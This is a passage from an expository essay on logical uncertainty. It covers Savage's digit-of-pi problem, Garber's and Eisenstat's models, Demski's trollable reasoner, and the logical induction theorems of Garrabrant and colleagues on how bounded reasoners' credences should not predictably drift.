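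Asvin G. (2026), in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, describes mathematicians as experimenters of this kind. They think up side questions that bear on a conjecture, settle some of them by computing, and use the results to update a web of connected beliefs. In one example, a calculation raises a mathematician's confidence in a conjecture from 50% to 95%. By conservation of expected evidence, if passing a check has this effect, she can have given it at most a 53% chance of passing, since 0.53 × 0.95 is already about 0.5. Had she been 90% sure of a pass, a pass could have raised her confidence to 56% at most. A mathematician who is often greatly encouraged by checks she was sure would succeed is violating conservation of expected evidence.

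A classical Bayesian cannot treat a computation as an experiment, because logical omniscience fixes the probability of every output at 0 or 1 in advance. Conditioning on computations therefore requires giving up some part of the classical theory, and the main proposals differ over which part.

### Savage's digit of pi

Savage stated the difficulty in 1967 as a complaint about his own theory. To comply fully with the theory, a person who must risk money on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit, even if computing it cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that this would lead to paradox but could not prove it.

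Ian Hacking offered a remedy in the same year, in "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability". The Dutch book argument for coherence is about bettors who lose whatever happens, which usually means in every logically possible case. Hacking counted only the cases the bettor can't yet rule out. Someone who hasn't computed the digit can't rule out any of its ten values, so for each value they may set a price of ten cents on a ticket that pays a dollar if that value is correct. The ten tickets together cost a dollar and exactly one will pay out, so a bookie who hasn't computed the digit either has no sure way to profit.

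Hacking holds that which credences are coherent depends on what the person knows, not on logic alone. A price for a bet that was acceptable may therefore become a mistake once the person has worked something out. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) builds on this idea and adds an account of how people should change their credences when they learn a logical fact.

The statistician I. J. Good let probabilities change through thought alone, and called them first evolving and later dynamic probabilities. One of his examples was a chess player who looks two moves deeper and revises the chance of winning, although nothing on the board has moved. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Daniel Garber examines a model of this sort, in which coherence is a goal rather than a standing requirement. When the reasoner learns that a hypothesis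 h entails some evidence e, it raises its credence in e given h to 1, then adjusts its other credences until they are coherent again, or as nearly so as its knowledge of logic allows.

Garber complains that there are too many ways to make the repair. The reasoner can lower its credence in h, raise it or leave it unchanged, and all three are consistent with the model. This is a serious gap for the question of foreseeable change, because a reasoner could raise its credence in h after every such discovery, and know in advance that it would, without breaking any rule.

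Garber therefore prefers ordinary conditioning, and he defends it with an example from the history of science. In 1915 Einstein supported his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured more than half a century earlier. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that a Bayesian cannot explain how such old evidence supported the theory, because the measurement already had probability 1 and conditioning on something certain changes nothing. Garber replies that Einstein learned a logical fact, namely that his theory entailed the measurement.

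To let a Bayesian learn such a fact, Garber gives up on a single set of probabilities for everything science might want to express. He compares the theory to a hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the sentences that matter to the problem at hand. One of these sentences is "h entails e", which is treated as a single unit with no parts, so coherence allows it any probability. To give the sentence some of its meaning, Garber requires a reasoner who is certain of h, and certain that h entails e, to be certain of e. He proves that even with this rule a coherent reasoner can be uncertain about almost every entailment.

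Garber's own numerical example shows how the discovery can support the theory. The evidence e is certain throughout, and the reasoner's credences are these:

| | h entails e | h does not entail e |
|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The credence in h starts at 0.4. Discovering that h entails e raises it to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. Garber stops there, but the expected credence also depends on the other column. Discovering that h does not entail e would lower the credence to 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. The first discovery has a probability of 0.4 and the second 0.6, so the expected credence is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × (0.1/0.6), which is 0.4 again.

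Garber observes that not knowing the smallest prime above one million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. His model treats both kinds of ignorance alike, but it does so by leaving the reasoner free to choose the numbers in the table. Coherence would equally permit a table in which discovering the entailment counted against h.

The calculator also handles only the sentences that someone has entered, but thinking can produce new ones. Asvin G. gives the example of a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed, where the question is whether dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Each failed attempt is very weak evidence that no arrangement works. Then someone notices that the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour,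 so no arrangement can work. A reasoner whose list of possible results contained only attempted arrangements had no probability for this colour argument, so it cannot condition on it. It could still have had an expectation about its later credence, so the reflection principle covers this case even though conditioning does not.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, restate Savage's challenge as the problem of learning from "mere thinking and/or computing". They discuss Good's "statistician's stooge", an assistant who sees everything and passes on only part of it. If the stooge computes the digit of pi and reports it without saying where it came from, the statistician can properly have given a 7 a probability of 0.1. Like the sealed envelope, this works only if the statistician does without a freely available fact, that the number is the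 digit of pi, and so violates the principle that people should use all their evidence.

Their own proposal, set out earlier in "What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?" (2012), replaces strict coherence with a measure of how far a person falls short of it. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in a claim and 0.5 in its denial will pay $1.10 for two tickets, one worth $1 if the claim is true and the other worth $1 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the person is sure to lose 10 cents. If both credences are 0.9, the sure loss is 80 cents. Dividing the loss by the size of the stakes gives a rate of incoherence, which a bounded reasoner can try to keep low. Applied to belief over time, this would make predictable drift a matter of degree. A reasoner at 0.40 who expects to be at 0.60 tomorrow does worse than one who expects to be at 0.41, but neither is simply irrational.

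### What a computation is worth

Once outputs have probabilities, we can answer Savage's worry about the cost of thinking. Suppose you win a dollar if you name the remote digit correctly. A guess is worth 10 cents and knowing the digit is worth a dollar, so computing it is worthwhile only if it costs less than 90 cents.

The general result behind this is a theorem that Good published in 1967, which concerns someone who can collect free information before choosing what to do. Write U(a | r) for the expected utility of an act a, given that the result is r. Then:

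Σᵣ P(r) × maxₐ U(a | r) ≥ maxₐ Σᵣ P(r) × U(a | r) = maxₐ U(a)

On the left, the person sees the result and then picks the best act for it. In the middle, they must pick one act for all results, which cannot be better. On the right, they choose now without seeing the result. Free information therefore never has negative expected value, and its expected value is positive whenever some possible result would change the choice to a strictly better act.

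The reasoner has ruled out 2, 3 and 5 as factors of the number near one million on the slip, so its credence that the number is prime is 0.271. Someone offers it a ticket for 30 cents that pays a dollar if the number is prime. At its current credence, it should refuse. If it first divides by 7, there is a 6/7 chance that its credence will rise to 0.317, and it should then buy the ticket for an expected gain of 1.7 cents. Otherwise it should still refuse. The division is therefore worth 6/7 of 1.7 cents, or about 1.4 cents, and the reasoner should do it if the effort costs less than that.

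Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied this approach to programs that must decide how long to deliberate, such as game players. They define the value of a computation as the expected advantage of the act the program will choose afterwards over the act it would choose now, minus the loss from the delay. They compare both acts using the estimates the program will have after the computation.

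The equality in Good's theorem requires zero expected drift. An act's present value must equal the average of its possible later values, which is conservation of expected evidence applied to utilities. Without this condition, the calculation goes wrong. The reasoner described earlier has a credence of 0.40 in a claim and is certain that its credence will be 0.60 tomorrow. Suppose it can buy a ticket for 50 cents that pays a dollar if the claim is true. By tomorrow's estimates, thinking it over will earn 10 cents, because the reasoner will buy a ticket that it then values at 60 cents. By today's estimates, thinking it over will lose 10 cents, because the ticket is worth only 40. A program that used only its later estimates would spend time on any computation that made it more confident, whether or not the confidence was justified.

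An expected drift of zero is not quite enough for Good's theorem. The listener whom Persi the magician will convince completely of heads or of tails expects no change on average. But suppose someone sells tickets that pay a dollar on heads for 97 cents. If Persi convinces the listener of heads, they will buy a ticket that they now think would be worth only 95 cents in that case, so they would do better not to listen. The theorem needs the strong form of reflection, in which the reasoner would now endorse each of the later credences it might act on. Conditioning on true results guarantees this.

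People could easily mistake one consequence of the theorem for drift. The expected value of each individual act stays the same, but the expected value of the best available act can rise and never falls. In the ticket example, the best act is worth zero before the division and 1.4 cents on average afterwards. A reasoner should therefore expect thinking to leave it better off, without expecting to become more confident of anything in particular.

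Nicholas Hay, Stuart Russell and colleagues gave the theory a fully Bayesian form in "Selecting Computations" (2012). A program choosing a move can simulate the rest of the game many times, and they treat each simulation as a noisy reading of the move's unknown value. The program's estimate is the expected value given all the readings so far, so it is a martingale by construction. They prove that if a program chooses its computations optimally, the expected number it runs is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each one. A longer plan would cost more on average than it could gain. In the bet on the digit of pi, where each step costs one cent, the limit is an average of 90 steps.

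The analogy with an experiment is nearly exact for simulations that use random moves, because the program is drawing a sample. For a deterministic calculation, the probabilities of the outputs have to come from something other than sampling, and the model assumes that the program has good ones.

### True theorems in a misleading order

So far the reasoner has known what it was going to compute and has had a probability for each output. But mathematicians often learn by coming across a proof or being shown one. If the reasoner conditions on each theorem it sees proved, as seems natural, someone who shows it only true theorems can drive its credence in an unsettled claim as low as they like, then as high as they like, and so on without end. Demski (2018) describes this problem in *An Untrollable Mathematician* and calls such a reasoner trollable.

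The result holds under modest conditions. A program must be able to calculate the reasoner's probabilities, and those probabilities must respect the elementary logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". Every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, must have a probability above zero, so that the reasoner can condition on it. The probability of the target claim x must be strictly between 0 and 1.

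The first step of the proof, which is mainly Scott Garrabrant's, is to show that there is always a theorem t to which the reasoner gives a probability of at most one half on the supposition that x is true. Suppose there were none. Given x, the reasoner would then think every theorem more likely than not, and every refutable sentence less likely than not, since the denial of a refutable sentence is a theorem. A program could use these probabilities to sort sentences, answering yes above one half and no otherwise. It would always give an answer, with yes for everything provable and no for everything refutable. Logicians have proved that no such program can exist. (Simply searching for a proof or a refutation won't do, because the search never ends for a sentence that has neither.)

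The troll finds such a t and shows the reasoner the sentence "if x, then t" instead of t itself. This sentence is also a theorem, because any sentence implies a theorem. Conditioning on it removes the possibilities in which x is true and t is false. These make up at least half of the reasoner's credence in x and none of its credence in not-x, so the odds on x fall by at least half. The reasoner's new probabilities meet the same conditions as the old ones, so the troll can repeat the process.

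If the credence in x starts at 0.5 and each theorem exactly halves the odds, the credence falls to 1/3, then 1/5, then 1/9, and is below 0.001 after ten theorems. To raise it again, the troll uses sentences of the form "if not x, then t", which lower the credence in not-x.

Each of the reasoner's steps is sensible on its own, because an unwelcome consequence is a reason for doubt. Many people become a little less sure of the axiom of choice, a basic principle of set theory, when they learn it implies that a ball can be cut into a few pieces and reassembled into two balls, each the size of the original. But x has infinitely many consequences that the reasoner has not yet recognised as true, and the troll can keep producing them.

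Demski also found that the troll can succeed by simply going through all the theorems in a fixed, predictable order, putting "if x, then" in front of each. The credence that survives in x is the credence that x is true along with every theorem used so far, and it shrinks to zero. If it did not, random sampling from the reasoner's probabilities would have some chance of producing a complete and consistent theory of arithmetic, and no computable distribution can do that. The same holds for not-x. As theorems come in, the credence in each side shrinks, and the order of the theorems determines which shrinks faster.

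A reasoner that searched for proofs in a bad order would have the same effect on its own beliefs, even without a troll. For example, someone who dislikes a conjecture and looks only for its strange consequences is selecting proofs as the troll would, without ever accepting a false statement.

### Why the credences need not settle down

Conditioning at every step is supposed to make the reasoner's credences a martingale. A martingale confined between 0 and 1 converges with probability 1, so endless swings in the credences seem to contradict this theorem.

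In the troll's first move, the credence in x is 0.5 and the credence in t given x is also 0.5, so the sentence "if x, then t" has a probability of 0.75. Learning that the sentence is true lowers the credence in x to 1/3. Learning that it is false would raise the credence in x to 1, since the sentence is false only when x is true and t is not. The expected credence is 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5, as conservation requires. But the reasoner was never going to learn that the sentence was false, because the troll had proved it before showing it and would have shown a different sentence if this one had not been provable.

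The reasoner learned that the troll had shown it this sentence, but it has no probabilities for events of that kind, so it conditions on the sentence alone. The reasoner with the sealed envelope would make the same mistake if it ignored that its friend speaks up only on finding a factor. With the troll, the expected changes balance an outcome that was bound to happen against one that could not happen.

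The credences do form a martingale in an imaginary experiment where the answer to each sentence is drawn at random according to the reasoner's probabilities, so the convergence theorem holds there. A reasoner whose credence has fallen to 0.01 assigns only about a 1% chance to its ever reaching 0.99, just as a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays fair games has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever reaching 99. The probability that the credence swings back and forth forever is zero. But convergence with probability 1 allows exceptions whose total probability is zero, and the troll's list of true theorems is one of them.

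Demski had also tried having the reasoner condition on a sentence being provable, rather than on the sentence itself. That is closer to what the reasoner learns, but the reasoner is still trollable because it still has no beliefs about which provable sentences it will see and when.

### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat found a way to supply the missing probabilities. His method uses a distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive probability. The reasoner imagines a sequence of sentences drawn at random from μ, in which any draw that contradicts the earlier sentences by the elementary logic of "and", "or" and "not" is discarded and replaced. The reasoner's credence in x is the probability that x appears somewhere in the sequence. When S is the fifth sentence proved, for example, the reasoner conditions on S being the fifth sentence in the sequence.

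A program can calculate these credences to any accuracy, and no troll can push them to 0 or 1. While x is unsettled, nature might announce it next, with probability at least μ(x). The credence in x therefore cannot fall below μ(x), however many consequences the troll reveals. Likewise, it cannot rise above 1 − μ(not-x).

The credences also converge for every order of true announcements, which is a stronger guarantee than convergence with probability 1. Demski notes that the limit depends only on which sentences the reasoner eventually hears, not on their order. If these include every logical truth, the limit is fully coherent, even though the reasoner began with only the most elementary logic.

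The strength of this guarantee depends on μ, whose values must add up to 1, so at most a hundred sentences can have a μ of 0.01 or more. For the rest, the guarantee would not stop a troll from pushing the credence below 1%. Mathematics has many infinite families of similar claims, such as those that assign the same property to different numbers, and the guarantee can keep the credence well above zero for only a few members of each.

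A reasoner with this prior is also slow to notice that a troll is selecting the sentences it sees. After a thousand sentences that all count against x, it still expects the next one to be an ordinary draw from μ, though a person would have suspected the source long before. The reasoner expects no drift in its probability for x, but an observer who has noticed the troll's strategy can easily predict the next fall. The construction also gives no reason why a remote digit of pi should have a 0.1 chance of being a 7. Logical inductors, which do not simply condition on proofs, have much stronger guarantees on both problems.

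### Coherent probabilities that no program can calculate

The troll exploits consequences that the reasoner has not yet recognised. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no program can calculate probabilities that already respect everything arithmetic can prove, so the reasoner cannot avoid the problem by starting with such probabilities.

Mercier and colleagues start from two demands that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made of any inductive logic, meaning a system that assigns probabilities to the sentences of a formal language. The language should be rich enough for real science, so it needs at least arithmetic, and people should be able to find the probabilities, ideally by computing them. A well-known framework by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. Mercier and colleagues show that no formula of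 arithmetic can define such probabilities, so no program can compute them either. Such a formula would define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. Gaifman and Snir knew this and required only that the probabilities of simple empirical sentences be definable, but that requirement doesn't cover the mathematical claims that matter here.

Mercier and colleagues then weaken the requirement, so that only what the axioms can prove must have probability 1. Suppose a program could calculate probabilities of this kind. It could then go through all the sentences in order, calculating at each one until it found that either the sentence or its denial had positive probability together with the choices made so far, and adopting that one. The chosen sentences would form a consistent theory that contains arithmetic and settles every question. Gödel's incompleteness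 theorem says that no program can produce such a theory, so no program can calculate these probabilities.

A program can approximate some of these probability functions by putting out a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right probability of any sentence. But nobody can tell at any stage how far off the current guess is, or even whether it is too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues conclude that such functions are of no practical use to finite reasoners. Conservation also holds only for the probabilities in the limit, while a bounded reasoner only ever has the guesses, which change as it computes. Nothing in the construction prevents these guesses from drifting in a way that others, or the reasoner itself, could predict.

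So a computable reasoner fails to recognise some of what its axioms prove, and has to learn it. Mercier and colleagues leave open what a computable probability function would look like if it learned logic in a natural way. One of their suggestions is to require only that a reasoner be certain of B once it has learned A and learned that A implies B. Garber imposed essentially this rule in 1983, and Eisenstat's prior satisfies it.

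### Whether probability is the right tool

Cosma Shalizi (2021), in *Bayesianism in Math*, thinks the whole approach is misconceived. In Andrei Kolmogorov's standard theory of 1933, a probability is a weight on sets of points. Shalizi argues that for mathematical claims, the points would have to be something like worlds in which the axioms hold. If a conjecture follows from the axioms, it already has probability 1, which is logical omniscience again, so there is nothing to learn. If the axioms leave the conjecture open, its probability can be between 0 and 1, but new theorems will never change that probability, because every theorem already has probability 1.

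One solution Shalizi considers is to give probabilities only to claims that follow easily from the axioms. A hard conjecture would then have no probability of its own, only an upper and a lower bound taken from the easier claims around it. But the easier claims all have probabilities of 0 or 1, so the bounds are uninformative. He concludes that a Bayesian agent, which has no need to do mathematics, is a very bad model of a mathematician.

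The argument is sound for worlds in which the axioms hold, but the points in Kolmogorov's theory don't have to be such worlds. Before the reasoner divides the number on the slip by 7, it can use a space with two points, one for each result, and weights of 1/7 and 6/7. Garber's points are combinations of answers to the questions on the calculator, and Eisenstat's are sequences of announcements. All three spaces obey the usual rules of probability. Some of their points describe things that cannot happen, which lets the reasoner be uncertain about them.

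Shalizi's objection does count against the weights. We can use facts about a die or a population to decide what weight to give a possible throw or sample, but it is much less clear how we could find the right weight for an impossibility. A reasoner can obey every rule in Garber's system and still give each of a thousand remote digits of pi a 0.9 chance of being a 7. Like the reasoner who starts every number at a 0.5 chance of being prime, it would expect no drift in its beliefs, though anyone with a tally of the known digits would expect them to drift.

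## Logical induction: no cheap strategy can profit from the drift

If a reasoner gives every remote digit of pi a 0.9 chance of being a 7, a bettor with a tally of the known digits could keep winning money from it with almost no calculation, although any single bet might lose. Garrabrant and colleagues test how well a reasoner handles logical uncertainty by whether it is vulnerable to losses of this kind. They call a reasoner that passes the test a logical inductor. They proved that, in the long run, a logical inductor expects its credences to stay the same on average, even when only further computation will change them.

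### Sentences as one-dollar tickets

The reasoner's credences are prices in a market. On each day n, it publishes a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence of a formal language that can describe numbers and computer programs. A ticket on a sentence φ is worth a dollar if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. If the reasoner's price for φ is 0.75, it must buy or sell as many of these tickets as its customers want at 75 cents each.

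A source of proofs, which Garrabrant and colleagues call a deductive process, adds a finite number of theorems to a public list each day and never removes any. In their standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. Every theorem appears eventually, but some that take one line to state have extremely long proofs, and the reasoner has to assign them sensible probabilities long before they appear.

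The customers are computer programs called traders. On day n, a trader may compute for a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰. Computer scientists call this polynomial time and use it as a rough boundary for practical computation. The trader then places an order, which is a formula for how many tickets it will buy or sell depending on the prices so far, including today's. The order must vary continuously with the prices, so a trader that buys below 50 cents and sells above it has to taper off its purchases as the price rises toward 50 cents.

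A trader usually holds tickets on sentences that are still undecided, so scoring a trader requires a way to value those tickets. On day n, the trader's tickets and cash have a value under each way of labelling sentences true or false that respects the logic of "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the theorems on the list true. A trader exploits the reasoner if these values, over all days and labellings, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

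Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and a trader buys one ticket a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 by then. From that day on, every ticket is worth a dollar, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever.

A trader can also make money on sentences that no one will ever settle. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but prove neither φ nor ψ alone. A trader buys ten tickets on φ at 20 cents each and ten on ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in all. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, every remaining labelling makes φ or ψ true, so the tickets are worth at least $10.

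This standard is more lenient than a ban on Dutch books because it allows losses to bookies who have done an enormous calculation, but it is also stricter because it counts profits that build up over many risky bets.

### Finding prices that no trader can exploit

The prices on day n depend on the traders' orders, which depend on the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues handle this circularity by looking for a fixed point, which is an input that a rule leaves unchanged. For example, with one sentence and one trader, the trader might order 0.7 − p tickets when the price is p, where a negative order is a sale. The rule adds the order to the price and limits the result to between 0 and 1. It changes a price of 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. A price of 0.7 is a fixed point, because the trader orders nothing at that price.

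By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, such a rule has a fixed point for any finite number of sentences, as long as the orders vary continuously. At the fixed point, the trader makes no trades, except perhaps to buy tickets at a full dollar or sell them for nothing, and it can't profit from either.

With several traders, the algorithm adds up their orders, giving some more weight than others. Suppose the trader above has a weight of 1/2 and a second trader, with a weight of 1/4, orders 0.4 − p tickets. The combined order is 0.45 − 0.75p, which is zero at a price of 0.60. At that price, the first trader buys 0.05 tickets and the second sells 0.05. The price is the average of the two traders' values for the ticket, with the first counting twice as much.

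To deal with all polynomial-time traders, the algorithm works down a list of them, adding one each day. It gives every trader accounts with loss allowances of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and closes an account once its losses might have reached the allowance. The kth trader's account with an allowance of b dollars has a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ in the combined order. On day n, the algorithm searches through fractions until it finds prices at which the combined order can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The total gain therefore never exceeds a dollar.

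If a trader on the list exploited the prices, one of its accounts would grow without limit. The other accounts together can lose at most $2 after weighting, so the combined total would also grow without limit. But the total always stays below $1, so no trader on the list exploits the prices.

The algorithm has to run more and more traders, so it does more computing than any one of them. The criterion admits only bookies that are slower than the reasoner, which rules out the bookie who wins by running a copy of the reasoner ahead on a faster computer.

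It also prevents the endless swings that a troll can cause in a reasoner who conditions on each new proof. If a price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy a ticket at each low and sell it at each high, making at least 20 cents each time and never risking more than 40. The price of every sentence therefore converges. Garrabrant and colleagues use similar trades to prove that the limiting prices obey the probability axioms. They also prove that if no efficient method can predict a given sequence of remote digits of pi, the reasoner learns to give each digit about a 0.1 chance of being a 7 until it can work out the digit.

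### Four theorems about later credences

The reasoner's algorithm is a computer program, so the formal language can describe it. "The price of φ on day 1,000 will be above 0.7" is therefore a sentence in that language, and the reasoner must set a price for it like any other.

We can define an expected value from such prices. Let X be a number between 0 and 1 that a formula defines, such as the reasoner's credence in φ on day 1,000. The expected value of X on day n, written Eₙ[X], is the average price that day of the n sentences "X is above 0", "X is above 1/n", and so on up to "X is above (n − 1)/n". If n is 10 and the reasoner is certain that X is 0.6, it prices six of these sentences at a dollar and four at zero, so the expected value is 0.6.

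The theorems compare day n with a later day f(n). Garrabrant and colleagues call f a deferral function if f(n) is always greater than n and a program can calculate f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). The functions n + 1, n² + 1 and 2ⁿ all qualify. The time limit ensures that a trader that opens a deal on day n can work out by day f(n) that the deal is due to close.

The theorems also concern sequences of claims. A sequence φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … is efficiently computable if a program can write down φₙ in time polynomial in n, however hard φₙ is to prove. Here m stands for f(n), and Pₙ for the prices on day n. The sign ≈ means the gap between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows. Inside the brackets, Pₘ(φₙ) stands for a description of a future price, whose value the reasoner usually can't calculate on day n.

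Expected Future Expectations (Theorem 4.12.1) applies to any efficiently computable sequence of quantities X₁, X₂ and so on between 0 and 1:

Eₙ[Xₙ] ≈ Eₙ[Eₘ[Xₙ]]

The reasoner's estimate today is, in the limit, the estimate it expects to have later. No Expected Net Update (Theorem 4.12.2) is the same result for credences:

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[Pₘ(φₙ)]

This is the expectation form of reflection, except that current credence has to match expected future credence only in the limit. A logical inductor can have a credence of 0.40 in a claim while expecting to have 0.60 later, but only finitely many times along any one efficiently computable sequence of claims. The same holds for any fixed gap, such as 0.02.

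The conditional version (Theorem 4.12.3) adds a weight wₘ between 0 and 1, which can be any continuous function of the prices up to day m that a program can write down efficiently:

Eₙ[Xₙ × wₘ] ≈ Eₙ[Eₘ[Xₙ] × wₘ]

Suppose the weight is 1 when the later estimate of Xₙ is clearly above 0.7 and 0 when it is below. Dividing both sides by the expected weight then shows that the reasoner's present estimate of Xₙ, given that its later estimate will be above 0.7, matches the later estimate it expects under the same condition. This is informative only if the expected weight does not shrink to zero.

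The weights expose a fault that No Expected Net Update does not. A listener whom Persi the magician will completely convince still expects no change in credence on average. Persi will convince the listener of heads with probability 0.5. If those cases get a weight of 1 and the rest get 0, the two sides of the equation are 0.475 and 0.5, because the chance of heads in those cases is 0.95 but the listener's credence will be 1. A logical inductor cannot keep expecting to make errors of this size.

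The last theorem is Self-Trust (4.12.4). Let 1(φₙ) be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false, and choose any efficiently computable margins δₙ greater than zero. The thresholds pₙ can be any probabilities that a program can efficiently specify, if necessary as a continuous function of the prices so far. Let G be a gradual threshold that is 0 for credences up to pₙ, rises in a straight line, and is 1 from pₙ + δₙ upwards. Then:

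Eₙ[1(φₙ) × G(Pₘ(φₙ))] ≳ pₙ × Eₙ[G(Pₘ(φₙ))]

The sign ≳ means that any amount by which the left side is less than the right shrinks to zero. Roughly, if the reasoner supposes that it will later be more than 95% confident of a claim, it is at least 95% confident of the claim on that supposition, even if it now thinks the claim unlikely.

### The trade behind No Expected Net Update

Suppose a reasoner repeatedly prices φₙ at 40 cents on day n while expecting its price on day m to be 60 cents. Like the bookie in the two-day betting argument, a trader can buy a ticket on φₙ and sell a certificate on the reasoner's later credence. Here the certificate is a bundle of the tickets that define the expected value. These trades put the trader 20 cents ahead on day n. On day m, the ticket and the certificate should have the same price, so the trader can reverse both trades and keep the 20 cents.

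The proof in the appendix follows this reasoning but doesn't construct this particular trader. It starts from a theorem about self-knowledge, which says that on day m the reasoner's expected value for its own credence that day is close to the actual credence. The trader relies on this theorem when it buys back the certificate. A package of one ticket bought and one certificate sold therefore has a price close to zero on day m.

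The proof then uses a result called Expectation Preemptive Learning to infer the price on day n from the price on day m. If the packages in a sequence are always going to be worth about zero on some later day, the reasoner must learn to price them at about zero from the start. The trading happens in the proof of a more general version of this result, where a trader buys underpriced packages and sells them once the price has risen. In the example, the package costs minus 20 cents on day n and about zero on day m.

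As in the two-day argument, the trader's profit does not depend on whether φₙ is true, because it sells everything it bought.

In the formal version, unlike in two days of betting, a trader that opened a new deal every day could run up unlimited debts while it waited for old ones to close. Suppose it spends a dollar every day, and the dollar spent on day k returns two dollars on day 4k. By day n it has spent n dollars and recovered about n/2, so its debts keep growing even though every deal is profitable. The proof avoids this by scaling down the trader's new deals so that the open ones never total more than a dollar. The trader's profits still grow without limit if the reasoner makes the same mistake infinitely often.

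### A sentence about its own future price

Gödel showed how to write a sentence of arithmetic that refers to itself. His method lets us define χₙ as the sentence "the price of this sentence on day f(n) will be below 0.5". Garrabrant and colleagues compare such sentences to a question from a friend with a precise brain scanner, who asks how confident you are that at ten tomorrow morning, your confidence in this very claim will be below a certain level.

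If the price on day m is clearly below 0.5, the sentence is true and traders can easily profit by buying tickets on it. If the price is clearly above 0.5, the sentence is false and they can easily profit by selling. The price is stable only if it is extremely close to 0.5 and no efficient trader can predict which side it will be on. On day n, the reasoner's credence in χₙ and the credence it expects to have on day m are both close to 0.5, so it foresees no drift.

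The strong form of reflection, which requires P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) to equal r, cannot be satisfied here. If the later credence r is below 0.5, the sentence is true, so the reasoner's current credence conditional on that value must be 1. If r is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, so the conditional credence must be 0, and in neither case does it equal r. Not just logical inductors but all coherent reasoners face this problem if they understand the sentence and have a definite credence in it on day m.

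A version of Self-Trust with a sharp threshold would fail for the same reason. The reasoner gives a probability of about 0.5 to the claim that the price of χₙ on day m will be 0.5 or more, because this claim is the denial of χₙ. Exact self-trust would require a credence in χₙ of at least 0.5 conditional on this claim, so the probability of both being true would have to be at least about 0.25. But the two contradict each other, and the reasoner learns to give their conjunction a probability close to zero.

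The theorem still holds with a gradual threshold. If δₙ is 0.01 and the price on day m is 0.500001, then G is only 0.0001. The reasoner expects any excess over 0.5 to be tiny even compared with δₙ, so the expected value of G is close to zero, and so are both sides of the inequality. A logical inductor's credence in χₙ is close to 0 if it supposes that its later credence will be exactly 0.5. The credence is about 0.5 if it supposes only that its later credence will be extremely close to 0.5, because χₙ is then about as likely to be true as false.

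The same sentences show why no polynomial-time program can be a logical inductor. If one were, a trader could calculate the exact price of χₙ on day m before placing its order. It could then buy one ticket if that price would be below 0.5 and sell one otherwise, winning about 50 cents every time.

### What the theorems do not guarantee

All four theorems describe what happens as n grows without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we change its prices on any finite number of days. A reasoner could therefore spend its first billion days pricing claim after claim at 0.40, while expecting to price each one at 0.60 the next day, and still meet the logical induction criterion.

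There is no general way to calculate how long prices will take to become reliable. Suppose a program could tell us, for any theorem, the day from which its price would stay above 0.99, and could do the same for every other level below 1. We could then decide whether any sentence was provable by searching for a proof while checking whether its price was ever below one of these levels after the day given for that level. An unprovable sentence would eventually fail this check, because its price settles somewhere below 1. But no program can decide what is provable in arithmetic, so no program can give us these days. This result concerns credences in theorems rather than drift, but the results about later credences don't give a useful rate of convergence either.

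The criterion also allows a trader to make a bounded profit, and we can calculate the bound for the algorithm above. The combined total stays below $1 and the other accounts lose at most $2, so an account with weight w can gain at most 3/w dollars. The twentieth trader's $1 account has a weight of 1/2²¹, so it can gain at most about $6.3 million. At 20 cents a deal, the trader could profit from foreseeable drift about 31 million times. Useful strategies may be much further down the list, where the limits are far higher.

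Long delays make the guarantee weaker still. If f(n) is 2ⁿ and a trader makes one deal at a time, starting on day 3, it closes the first deal on day 8, the next on day 256, and the third on day 2²⁵⁶, a 78-digit number. The theorem still holds, but the trader has very few chances to profit from a mistake.

No Expected Net Update adds little for one fixed sentence, such as the claim that no odd number is perfect. We can apply the theorem by repeating the sentence every day, but the sentence's price converges anyway, so any foreseeable change must eventually shrink to zero. The theorem is more useful for sequences that keep introducing new and harder claims. In both cases, it does not establish whether the reasoner's credence in a particular claim on a particular day has a foreseeable drift.

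These theorems are about what the reasoner itself expects. Another guarantee is about how its credences compare with the answers. For a claim that the axioms settle, the reasoner's credence ends at 0 or 1, so the answer minus today's credence is the net change still to come. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the average of these differences returns to about zero infinitely often, and that if the average converges, it converges to zero. This holds for any infinite selection of claims that a program can efficiently pick out from the credences so far.

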